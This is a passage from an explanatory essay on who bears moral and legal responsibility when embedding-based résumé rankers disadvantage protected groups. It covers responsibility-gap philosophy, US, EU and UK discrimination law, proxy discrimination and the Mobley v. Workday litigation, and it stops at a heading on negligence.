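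Reading the weights would help most with a disparity that nobody knew to test for. Someone who went through the list for an accounting advertisement might notice a negative weight for softball or for volunteering at a mosque, and could then design an audit around it. The Tülu 3 case shows that such discoveries are possible. But there are tens of thousands of features, and many of their descriptions are vague or duplicated, so even a careful reader could miss the one that matters.

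## Who is responsible for a discriminatory effect that nobody foresaw?

If an embedding ranks a protected group lower and nobody foresaw it, the people who supplied the system and those who chose to use it are usually still morally responsible, because they had reason to expect some difference between groups and could have tested for it. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody could reasonably have expected the effect, or when several companies each took reasonable care and the result was still discriminatory.

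### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do. The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different actions.
2. The makers and operators of a machine have this control only if they can predict what it will do.
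3. They cannot predict what a learning machine will do in a particular situation.
4. So when such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible.

The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by explaining in the instructions what to expect. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

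Nobody can write such instructions for a machine that changes its own rules. Matthias imagines an elevator that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The delay makes the executive miss a meeting, which proves costly. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the elevator has changed its settings since it was installed. It also learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable.

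Some harms already happen without anyone being responsible for them. If a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody blames the technician on Earth, because radio signals take 20 minutes to reach the vehicle. Society bears the loss. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common.

### Does the argument apply to résumé ranking?

Unlike Matthias's elevator, which keeps learning while people use it, an embedding model typically keeps the same weights while it ranks applicants. An employer can therefore test the same model it will use. If the provider replaces the model or the employer fine-tunes it, the employer can test the new version too.

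Matthias also points out that people cannot look up what a trained neural network has learned and have to infer it from tests. This is largely true of embeddings. Tests can support statistical predictions, but Matthias considers these useless for deciding who is responsible, because even if 97% of elevators perform almost perfectly, a particular one can still go wrong.

But discrimination against a group is a statistical pattern. Suppose tests show that having a woman's name lowers an applicant's chance of reaching the shortlist from 10% to 8%. If 5,000 women apply, the employer can expect about 100 of them to lose a place on the shortlist because of their names, though it cannot tell which ones. If it uses the system anyway, it knows enough to be responsible for the result.

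Control doesn't always require prediction either. An employer that cannot predict how a system will rank applicants can lengthen the shortlist, ask recruiters to read a sample of the rejected applications, or decide not to use the system. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators that learn without adequate warnings, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative. That defence is weaker in hiring, because people can read the applications instead. They may discriminate too, as they did at St George's, but the employer still has to justify choosing the system over them.

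The claim that responsibility requires control is most convincing when "responsibility" means blame. A manager who has done nothing wrong may still owe a rejected applicant an explanation and a second look at the application.

### Blame for the decision to use it

People can be blamed for using an unpredictable system even if they could not control what it then did, just as a driver who falls asleep at the wheel can be blamed for setting out exhausted. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians. The commander could not have predicted the killings in detail but is to blame for the decision to use the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the same reasoning is more controversial for the system's developers,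 who have less say in whether it is used.

An earlier decision can make someone responsible for an unforeseen effect only if they had some reason at the time to expect harm of that kind. An employer that did not know its software could discriminate is excused only if it is not to blame for its ignorance. That depends on whether it had reason to look into the matter, how much effort it would have taken, and whether it would have found the problem. An employer that never asked its vendor about differences between groups has a poor excuse, and a vendor that avoids testing so that it can later claim ignorance has none. An employer that commissioned a careful test and missed an unusual effect has a much better excuse.

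It can be hard to say how far back to trace responsibility. A small firm may not have tested its software because it did not know such tests existed. We then have to ask whether it should have known about them, which may depend on what the vendor told it.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* discusses a case of unforeseen discrimination from Baum and colleagues. Herbert, who screens job applications, rejects April's because an accredited system recommended rejection. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe that it is not, and he cannot see how it reached its recommendation. He seems to have a good excuse. The accrediting body may not have one if it tested for sex and race bias only separately, because researchers had described biases against groups defined by both by 2020.

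### Kroll on inscrutability

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that people who call a system inscrutable are looking at its machinery instead of the decisions behind it, which they should examine. Anyone who deploys a system has decided that it is adequate for some purpose, and others can examine the reasons for that decision. An advertising company, for example, may be unable to say why someone saw a particular advertisement, but it still spends money on the system because it has measured clicks and profits and is satisfied with them.

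An employer can answer similar questions about a résumé ranker without understanding any of the embedding's coordinates. It can explain why it treated similarity to the advertisement as a sign of suitability, what alternatives it rejected, what it measured before it started using the system, and who decided that the results were good enough. If it measured the hours its recruiters saved but not the differences between groups, it made a choice about what to measure.

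Kroll says that calling a system's effects unforeseeable amounts to apologizing for its failures in advance. Doctors cannot foresee every outcome either, but we still expect them to meet a standard of care, and Kroll calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice. What people can foresee depends on their background. Activists and journalism scholars were probably better placed than programmers to foresee fake news on social media. Even if a vendor's engineers did not expect a form of discrimination, someone else might have been able to warn them about it.

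This is a good reply to anyone who uses opacity as a blanket excuse, but it doesn't show that someone is to blame for every harm. Kroll accepts that demanding perfect foresight would be unreasonable. An investigator who examines a company's reasons can find out who made a decision, and may conclude that it was sensible.

### Unforeseen and unforeseeable effects

People could have predicted some of the effects that nobody foresaw. COMPAS is a risk score that American courts use in decisions such as bail. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that Black arrestees were nearly twice as likely as white arrestees to get a high-risk rating that proved wrong. Kroll notes that this difference followed mathematically from the groups' different arrest rates and the designers' goal of having a given score mean the same risk for everyone.

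To see why, suppose each group has 1,000 people. In each group, 60% of those rated high-risk are later rearrested, as are 20% of those rated low-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Later rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high-risk | 750 | 250 |
| Rated high-risk but not rearrested | 300 | 100 |
| Share of those not rearrested who were rated high-risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

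The ratings are equally reliable for both groups, yet people in group A who are not rearrested are about four times as likely to have had a high-risk rating as those in the other group. Anyone who knew the two rearrest rates could have calculated this before using the score.

Other effects are unforeseeable at the time. Suppose that in 2015 a developer removed race from patients' records and trained a diagnostic network on X-rays alone. Radiologists widely believed that X-rays did not reveal race, so the developer had no reason to expect that the network might detect it and treat patients differently. Developers could no longer use that excuse after 2022, when Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can detect race from X-rays. Even in 2015, the developer could have compared error rates for patients of different races, which would have revealed any gap but not its cause.

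An effect can also be foreseeable in kind but not in detail. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop to save battery power, and then runs into a child. Its maker might not have predicted the galloping, but anyone who sells a home robot that can change how it walks can expect that it may hit someone.

Makers, vendors and large employers can now expect some disparity when embeddings rank résumés, though they usually need a test to tell which group it will disadvantage. Researchers showed in 2016 that embeddings carry gender stereotypes, Reuters reported on Amazon's recruiting models in 2018, and audits since 2024 have found that changing only the name on a résumé can move it up or down the ranking.

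According to Philosophy News, the business ethicist Daryl Koehn holds businesses responsible for whatever a reasonable person could anticipate, especially where a type of harm is well documented. When an outcome was unforeseeable, we should judge them less harshly, but they still have duties. Suppose an employer tests for the effects of sex, race and age but misses a penalty for the way people from one country format their résumés. It may have a good excuse the first time, but once an applicant complains, it has a reason to investigate.

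### How much care is enough?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish "fatalists" such as Matthias, who think the responsibility gap cannot be closed, from "deflationists", who think it is neither new nor a serious problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom they count as deflationists, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this, and Simpson and Müller think it can accept similar failures of AI if engineers make the risk as low as technically feasible and keep it low for each person.

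Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but they object that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care for AI, and they don't want to leave that decision to engineers. In medical negligence cases, courts have moved away from relying only on the opinion of other doctors, because a whole profession can have unreasonable standards. A vendor of résumé rankers could likewise follow industry practice and still be careless if the industry tests for sex and race but ignores disability.

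### Four gaps with different remedies

Matthias was mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI can create gaps in four forms of responsibility. The table applies their distinctions to hiring:

| Form of responsibility | Example of a gap | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: deserving blame for a wrong | No one at the company knew enough to prevent a biased ranking | Give a named person the knowledge and authority to prevent it |
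| Moral accountability: explaining one's actions to others | A recruiter cannot tell an applicant why she was rejected | Train recruiters to understand the system and their part in the decision |
| Public accountability: a public body's duty to explain itself to citizens | A city council cannot get an explanation from the company that ranks its applicants | Require disclosure in the contract, and keep officials who can understand it |
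| Active responsibility: working to prevent harm | Engineers think discrimination is the customer's problem | Make the duty part of their job, with the time and training to carry it out |

A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. A fund that compensated rejected applicants would not explain their rejections, and might give companies little reason to prevent more of them. Better explanations of the software would not help if nobody had the authority to act on them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore want organizations to ensure that, for every important action of a system, at least one person understands the system's limits and accepts that others may hold them responsible for the action.

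### Model maker, vendor and employer

Suppose an accountancy firm rejects a woman it would have shortlisted with a man's name. The firm ranked applicants using software from a vendor, which had fine-tuned another company's embedding model, so each of the three companies can blame the other two.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies them to machine learning.

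The barrier of "many hands" arises because so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell whose fault a failure is. Machine learning adds people who choose data, design the training and select the final model, and a pre-trained model already has many contributors of its own. In the accountancy example, the maker may have trained a general model without hiring in mind, the vendor adapted it, and the firm wrote the advertisement and set the cutoff. Cooper and colleagues think it is possible, though difficult, to trace harm through such a chain. An investigator could rank the same résumés with the original model and the vendor's version to see whether the difference existed before the vendor adapted the model.

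Software companies often treat bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because even a good model makes some errors. If a system for detecting skin cancer is 94% accurate, its developers can say they expected it to be wrong in the other 6% of cases. The vendor could likewise say that no ranking is perfect. That would explain why some good applicants lose out, but not why most of them are women. Cooper and colleagues add that as tools improve, an error that once seemed inevitable can become evidence of negligence.

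People may also blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet causes harm but intends nothing. Cooper and colleagues warn that people can blame mathematics in the same way. When ProPublica published its findings, Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that different definitions of fairness were incompatible. The definitions do conflict when the groups' rearrest rates differ, but people still chose which one to satisfy.

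The fourth barrier is ownership without liability. Companies claim strong rights over their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does in their terms of service. They may also refuse independent audits by claiming that their models are trade secrets. Cooper and colleagues describe a newer tactic of blaming users for misusing the product. The vendor might tell the firm in the contract to use its own judgement, even though the vendor advertises the software as a way to avoid reading most applications.

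De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, proposes that opacity is a fifth barrier. Publishing everything could expose personal data, help people game the system and harm companies commercially, so de Laat would give full access only to oversight bodies. Because even these bodies would struggle to interpret a complex model, de Laat prefers models that people can understand.

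Cooper and colleagues think that, in principle, everyone in the chain can be accountable, rather than a single culprit. A company may have to answer for a system even if it was not at fault, because it is best placed to explain the system or pay for the damage. The model maker could be responsible for disclosing what it knows about the effects of names and which uses it has not tested. The vendor could be responsible for testing the model for hiring and warning customers when it changes. The employer could be responsible for the results among its own applicants, since only the employer sees them all, and for correcting wrongful rejections.

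The barriers can change. Cooper and colleagues point out that many computer scientists treated discrimination as something they had to correct, and developed methods for doing so, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or an inherent property of machine learning.

### Can a real gap remain?

*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a gap as a case where the leading theories assign people less responsibility for an outcome than we intuitively think someone should bear. Such gaps can arise without any machine. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) discusses research on group decisions for which no individual is responsible. Suppose three managers agree to hire an applicant only if she has both the skills and the experience for a job. The first thinks she has both, the second only the skills, and the third only the experience. If they decide each requirement by majority vote, she passes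 both by two to one and gets the job, although two of the three managers think she should not.

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved that a procedure for decisions of this kind can avoid both such gaps and what they call fragmented responsibility only if one person decides everything. The companies in a hiring chain could be in a similar position if each met a reasonable standard and the combined result was still discriminatory. But people chose the voting procedure, just as companies choose their contracts, so both groups can answer for setting up an arrangement that leaves no one responsible for some problems.

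Other recent defenders of the gap focus more on AI agents that act independently. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem about accountability in groups of people and AI agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for such agents may become too diffuse to have any force, for example if an agent keeps running after its owner dies or if shell companies hide who controls it. These arguments apply less to an embedding that returns scores to a known employer. On the critics' side, *Responsibility gaps and technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) argues that the problem comes from how we think about responsibility, not from advanced technology. The example of the three managers somewhat supports this view.

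If a responsibility gap remains, someone could agree to fill it. Nyholm, Lang and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) consider having people take responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault when opaque AI is used in healthcare. An employer could similarly promise, before it uses a résumé ranker, to explain its decisions, reconsider disputed rejections and compensate applicants for any discrimination, whether or not anyone was to blame. Such a promise should come from someone with the power to keep it. A recruiter who cannot see the scores or change the shortlist could accept the blame but could not give a rejected applicant another chance.

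## Does the law require that the effect was intended or foreseeable?

The law usually requires neither. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, an employer can be liable for a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended or foresaw the effect, unless the employer can justify the practice. Intent matters most in the United States, where some claims fail without it. Negligence claims, where foreseeability matters most, seldom help a rejected applicant.

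In American law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact means using a neutral practice that puts a group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The closest European terms are direct and indirect discrimination, though direct discrimination covers more than disparate treatment does.

| Legal route | Must someone have intended the effect? | Must it have been foreseeable? | Can the defendant justify it? |
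|---|---|---|---|
| US equal protection clause (public bodies only) | Yes | Foreseeing it is not enough | Rarely |
| US disparate treatment | Yes | Foreseeing it is not enough | Rarely |
| US disparate impact | No | No | Yes |
| EU and UK direct discrimination | No | No | Rarely, except for age |
| EU and UK indirect discrimination | No | No | Yes |
| Negligence | No | Yes | Reasonable care is a defence |
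| EU product liability | No | No, but there is a defence for undiscoverable defects | No |

### Knowing about an effect and intending it

The leading American case on foreseen effects, *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), concerned a rule that anyone could read. Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service examination above everyone else who passed. Helen Feeney, a state employee, took an examination in 1973 and was ranked behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had lower scores. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, even though more than 98% of the state's veterans were men and legislators must therefore have known that it would keep many women out of good jobs.

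The Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" that harm. A judge may treat an inevitable effect as evidence that it was intended, but not as proof. In Feeney's case, the wish to reward veterans was a believable explanation for the rule, which also disadvantaged many men who had not served.

*Feeney* interprets the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public bodies. If a city ranked applicants with an embedding and an audit showed that women lost places because of it, the city would not violate the guarantee merely by continuing to use the embedding after learning this. Courts apply a similar test to disparate treatment by private employers under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

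However, intent doesn't require hostility. The Los Angeles water department made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The statistic was correct, but in 1978 the Supreme Court held that the department had broken Title VII by charging individual women more because of their sex. An employer that wrote St George's 3-point penalty for women into a program would probably break Title VII too, whatever its reasons.

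A claimant challenging the use of an embedding would have to show that someone chose or kept the model at least partly because it disadvantaged her group. Emails or minutes might show this, but there will be no such records if nobody foresaw the effect.

### Disparate impact since *Griggs*

A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent. The Duke Power Company in North Carolina used to employ Black workers only in its lowest-paid department. When Title VII took effect in 1965, the company began to require a high school diploma or passing scores on two general aptitude tests for better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate.

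In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the requirements were unlawful all the same, because they excluded Black workers and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the job. Congress wrote a version of this rule into Title VII in 1991. It has three stages:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
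3. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have met its needs with less discriminatory effect.

Statistics can establish a disparity at the first stage. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women with similar qualifications apply to an employer, and its software shortlists 10% of the men and 8% of the women. That gap of two percentage points is about 3.5 standard deviations from the gap of zero expected if sex made no difference. In 1977 the Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations is hard to attribute to chance. With 100 men and 100 women, the same percentages could easily arise by chance.

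The claimant must normally identify the specific part of the hiring process that causes the gap. But the 1991 law lets the claimant challenge the whole process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. This should help someone rejected by an embedding-based ranker, who cannot say which coordinate was responsible. The third stage may also help, because Seshadri and colleagues found that commercial embedding models differ in which groups they favour, so a claimant might find one that selects equally good candidates with a smaller gap.

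Intent still affects what a successful claimant receives. Under Title VII, a court can award back pay or order an employer to hire someone after finding a disparate impact, but it can award compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets an employer defend a practice that harms older people by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity.

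### Federal enforcement since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate impact liability. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, describes it as directing federal agencies to eliminate enforcement based on the theory. The agencies have since pulled back in each of the main areas:

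- **Employment.** The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) took down its guidance on AI and disparate impact in 2025. That September it told staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact.
- **Credit.** The federal regulator of national banks stopped examining them for disparate impact in July 2025. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize such claims.
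- **Housing.** In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed deleting its disparate impact regulations and leaving the matter to the courts.

An executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, though they must first complain to the EEOC and usually wait for a letter that allows them to sue. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act permits such claims, and an agency cannot overturn that ruling by deleting a regulation. Private plaintiffs' claims are weakest in credit, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact.

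The change matters in practice because private plaintiffs have to find their own evidence and lawyers, and an applicant sees only one rejection, while an agency can investigate thousands. Experts think there have been few lawsuits over hiring software partly because many applicants don't know when an employer has used it, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report published by Claims Journal.

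States can enforce their own laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, whether or not they intend it, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, Connecticut went further in October by barring employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. In December 2025, another executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The task force would have to persuade a court that a particular law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

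### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European law covers unforeseen effects in a similar way. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) argues that existing EU law can handle most algorithmic bias. An algorithm counts as a "provision, criterion or practice". If an applicant shows that the algorithm puts their group at a particular disadvantage, and that it has disadvantaged or would disadvantage them personally, the employer has to justify using it.

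The employer must have a legitimate aim. Finding competent staff qualifies, but saving money alone is unlikely to be enough. The algorithm must also be a suitable and necessary way to achieve the aim. "Necessary" means that a less discriminatory option would not achieve it and that the balance between the employer's interests and the applicant's is acceptable. Kelly-Lyth says that an employer should use an equally accurate but less biased system if it could reasonably obtain one.

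The main disagreement is over whether accurate prediction is enough to satisfy a court. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker argues that it probably is for an employer using an algorithm, because human judgement is unlikely to be as effective. Kelly-Lyth replies with a hypothetical model that scores applicants higher if they speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports. High scorers are in fact promoted quickly, but if managers are biased towards men, the model may be predicting whom they will favour. A court could therefore ask the employer to explain why these traits matter for the job.

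An employer using an embedding would find that question hard to answer, because the employer may not be able to tell which traits the embedding relied on. But existing cases may not require such an explanation. Kelly-Lyth says only that courts could develop the law in this direction.

Claimants do not have to explain the effect either, at least in the UK. The Home Office required some staff to pass a test before promotion, and a 2010 report found that the pass rate of ethnic minority candidates was 40.3% of the white candidates' rate. Nobody knew why the rates differed. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the claimants had to prove the disadvantage but not the reason for it. The Home Office could still try to justify the test, or to show that a particular person had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up. The court's reasoning fits a disparity that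 neither the employer nor the vendor can explain, although the case did not involve AI.

In December 2020, a tribunal in Bologna applied the law on indirect discrimination to an algorithm, ruling against Deliveroo over software that ranked its riders by reliability. The software treated riders who missed a shift to strike the same as riders who missed one for no good reason, so it disadvantaged people who took part in union activity, even though Deliveroo had not singled them out.

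As in the United States, intent can affect the remedy. If a British employment tribunal finds that indirect discrimination was unintentional, it may still award compensation, but it must first consider making a declaration or a recommendation.

### When a learned proxy is direct discrimination

An employer can try to justify indirect discrimination but usually cannot justify direct discrimination, so it matters a great deal which kind an algorithm's discrimination is. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that some biased algorithms discriminate directly, even if nobody gave them data on a protected characteristic or meant them to use one.

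Their argument rests on cases in which judges disregarded motive. In the 1980s, Eastleigh Borough Council let people of state pension age into its swimming pool free. The pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so when Mr and Mrs James went swimming, both aged 61, only he had to pay. The council wanted to help people on low incomes, but in 1990 the House of Lords held that charging Mr James was direct discrimination, because pension age depended entirely on sex and he would have got in free if he had been a woman.

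The EU's highest court took a similar view of pregnancy in *Dekker*, a Dutch case. An employer that rejects pregnant applicants rejects only women, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth call such criteria inherently discriminatory and argue that a machine can learn them as easily as a person can write them. Amazon's models marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. If that penalty applied only to women, it resembled the employer's refusal to hire pregnant applicants in *Dekker*.

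They identify a second kind of direct discrimination, in which a decision-maker's prejudice influences a decision, perhaps unconsciously. A model trained on prejudiced decisions may reproduce them. But this category is harder to apply to software, because judges look for the prejudice in a person's mental processes and have not developed a clear test that could work for a model.

#### Capacity and use

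Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, turned the argument about inherently discriminatory criteria into two tests. Proxy capacity is how well a protected characteristic can be recovered from other information, and proxy use is how much that information affects the model's output. Inherent direct discrimination requires the model to contain a criterion inextricably linked to the characteristic and to apply it in a way that leaves someone worse off.

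A probe can show that a model could use certain information in an embedding. Showing that the model does use it requires an experiment that changes the information and checks whether the output changes. In a simple linear model, the weight on the proxy is enough to show that the model uses it.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a job, and a model lowers the scores of applicants who went to a women's college and of those who play softball. The college penalty affects 40 women and no men, so it might be direct discrimination. The softball penalty affects 120 women and 30 men, so it would probably be indirect discrimination, which the employer could try to justify.

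Embeddings make this line harder to draw because they combine many weak signals. Weerts and colleagues note that a link to a protected characteristic may appear only when several features are combined, and that developers may not know about it. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys predicted gender almost perfectly from embeddings of complete biographies, but much less reliably from scrubbed ones, so only the complete biographies come close to a perfect link. No court has set a minimum accuracy, and judges may not want one.

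It can also be unclear whether a model uses a characteristic. Weerts and colleagues imagine a model for hiring programmers that gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject but a lot to years of programming experience. Changing only the subject on a computer science graduate's application hardly changes the score. But people who study computer science start programming earlier, so if the applicant had studied another subject, they would also have had less experience and a lower score. Whether the model uses degree subject depends on which change the investigator makes.

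#### Objections to the argument

British judges have sometimes insisted on a very close link between the reason for a decision and a protected characteristic. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that a bakery in Northern Ireland did not discriminate based on sexual orientation by refusing to make a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage, since people of any orientation may support gay marriage. An employer could likewise argue that people of any gender may play softball, or use most of the ordinary words from which a classifier can guess gender.

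The argument could also leave nothing to count as indirect discrimination, since almost any information correlates with some protected characteristic. Some American scholars answer this worry by looking at why a proxy predicts the outcome. An insurer might charge part-time workers less because more of them are women and women have fewer accidents. On this view, part-time work is a true proxy because it is useful to the insurer only as a stand-in for sex. A hiring model might score applicants with a wide vocabulary higher because vocabulary indicates education. If religious applicants had less education on average, they would tend to score lower, but vocabulary would not be a true proxy because the model isn't using it to detect religion.

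This distinction makes sense in principle but would be hard to apply to an embedding, because its developer may not know why a feature predicts anything. Weerts and colleagues also warn that the EU's highest court has treated inherently discriminatory criteria intuitively and sometimes inconsistently. They offer their tests as a way to spot the clearest cases, so a model could pass both and still be unlawful.

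The argument is most convincing for something like a women's college. It is weakest when a disparity comes from thousands of small associations, which may be usual with embeddings. A claimant in such a case would be safer relying on indirect discrimination.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

An important American case on hiring software is against a vendor, Workday, whose platform other companies use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform from 2017 onwards and was rejected every time, including for a job almost identical to work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. He submitted another application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

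Mobley's résumé doesn't include his race or age, but it lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. He argues that software could infer both from this. But a proxy doesn't show which group any bias would favour. Karvonen and Marks found that the language models they tested favoured candidates linked to Morehouse over those linked to some other colleges.

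#### Can a vendor be liable?

Title VII and the laws on age and disability discrimination apply to employers and employment agencies. Workday argued that it was neither. Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). But the laws define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged this.

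It made no difference that software did the work. Lin cited a 1982 case in which a company that ran pension plans was liable for using mortality tables that resulted in lower payments to women. She reasoned that, under Workday's argument, the pension company could have avoided liability by selling employers a program that did the same calculation. But not every software company is an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out older applicants, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent because it has taken no part in deciding whom to hire.

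At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that deliberately supplies employers with a tool that rejects everyone from historically Black colleges, without telling them it does so. The employers would lack intent because they didn't know, so if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin wanted to prevent that. Her ruling doesn't help with claims of intentional discrimination when the vendor was also unaware of the effect, but it allows applicants to sue a vendor for disparate impact.

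Lin let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday was aware of its tools' discriminatory effects, but Lin replied that awareness was not enough to show intent, much as the Supreme Court had held in *Feeney*. Mobley can ask to restore the dismissed claims if he finds evidence of intent. The EEOC had supported Mobley before federal policy changed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

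#### From one applicant to thousands

On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over, who could then join his age claim. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool, which uses AI to extract skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An embedding model could do a similar comparison, although Workday may use a different method.

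At the stage of the order, Mobley needed only plausible allegations that the applicants had something important in common. Lin decided that they did, because the question of whether Workday's system disadvantages people over 40 has the same answer for all of them. She did not find that the tool discriminates. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

In 2026, three more named plaintiffs joined the case, adding claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. Workday argued that the federal age law protects only employees, not applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view, but Lin rejected it in March, HR Dive reported.

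On 22 June Lin allowed the California claims to go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that under California law an agent such as Workday is liable for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs do not first have to prove that its customers are liable. Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

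The latest major ruling came in July, when Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A month earlier, a judge ruled that attorney–client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company does not have to hand it over. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to make sure they don't harm protected groups, but the plaintiffs cannot check this claim against the test results.

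#### What nobody has proved

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent whole classes of applicants. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports that the plaintiffs accuse Workday of training its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproducing existing biases, which Workday denies. On 10 November Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to split the age group into individual cases. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

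Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people, because each customer decides whether to switch the features on. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, since the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also says recruiters at each employer make the decisions.

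One of its points is that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This makes the rejections alone weaker evidence that the software had an effect. It does not rule out an effect, because most applications fail at any employer. To detect one, someone would have to compare how often older and younger applicants succeed with the features on and off.

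Mobley's own record of rejections is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Someone with a 1-in-13 chance on each application would have about a 1-in-3,000 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. But if a million such people each applied for 100 jobs, more than 300 would be rejected every time by chance alone, and they would be especially likely to sue. People's chances also differ for many reasons. Lin could accept the pattern as a reason to let the case continue, but it does not prove that Workday's software caused the rejections.

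The Workday case has so far established, in one trial court, that a vendor may be liable for a discriminatory effect it did not intend. No court has yet found that Workday's tools have a disparate impact on anyone. Even if the plaintiffs prove one, Workday can try to justify it.

### Negligence

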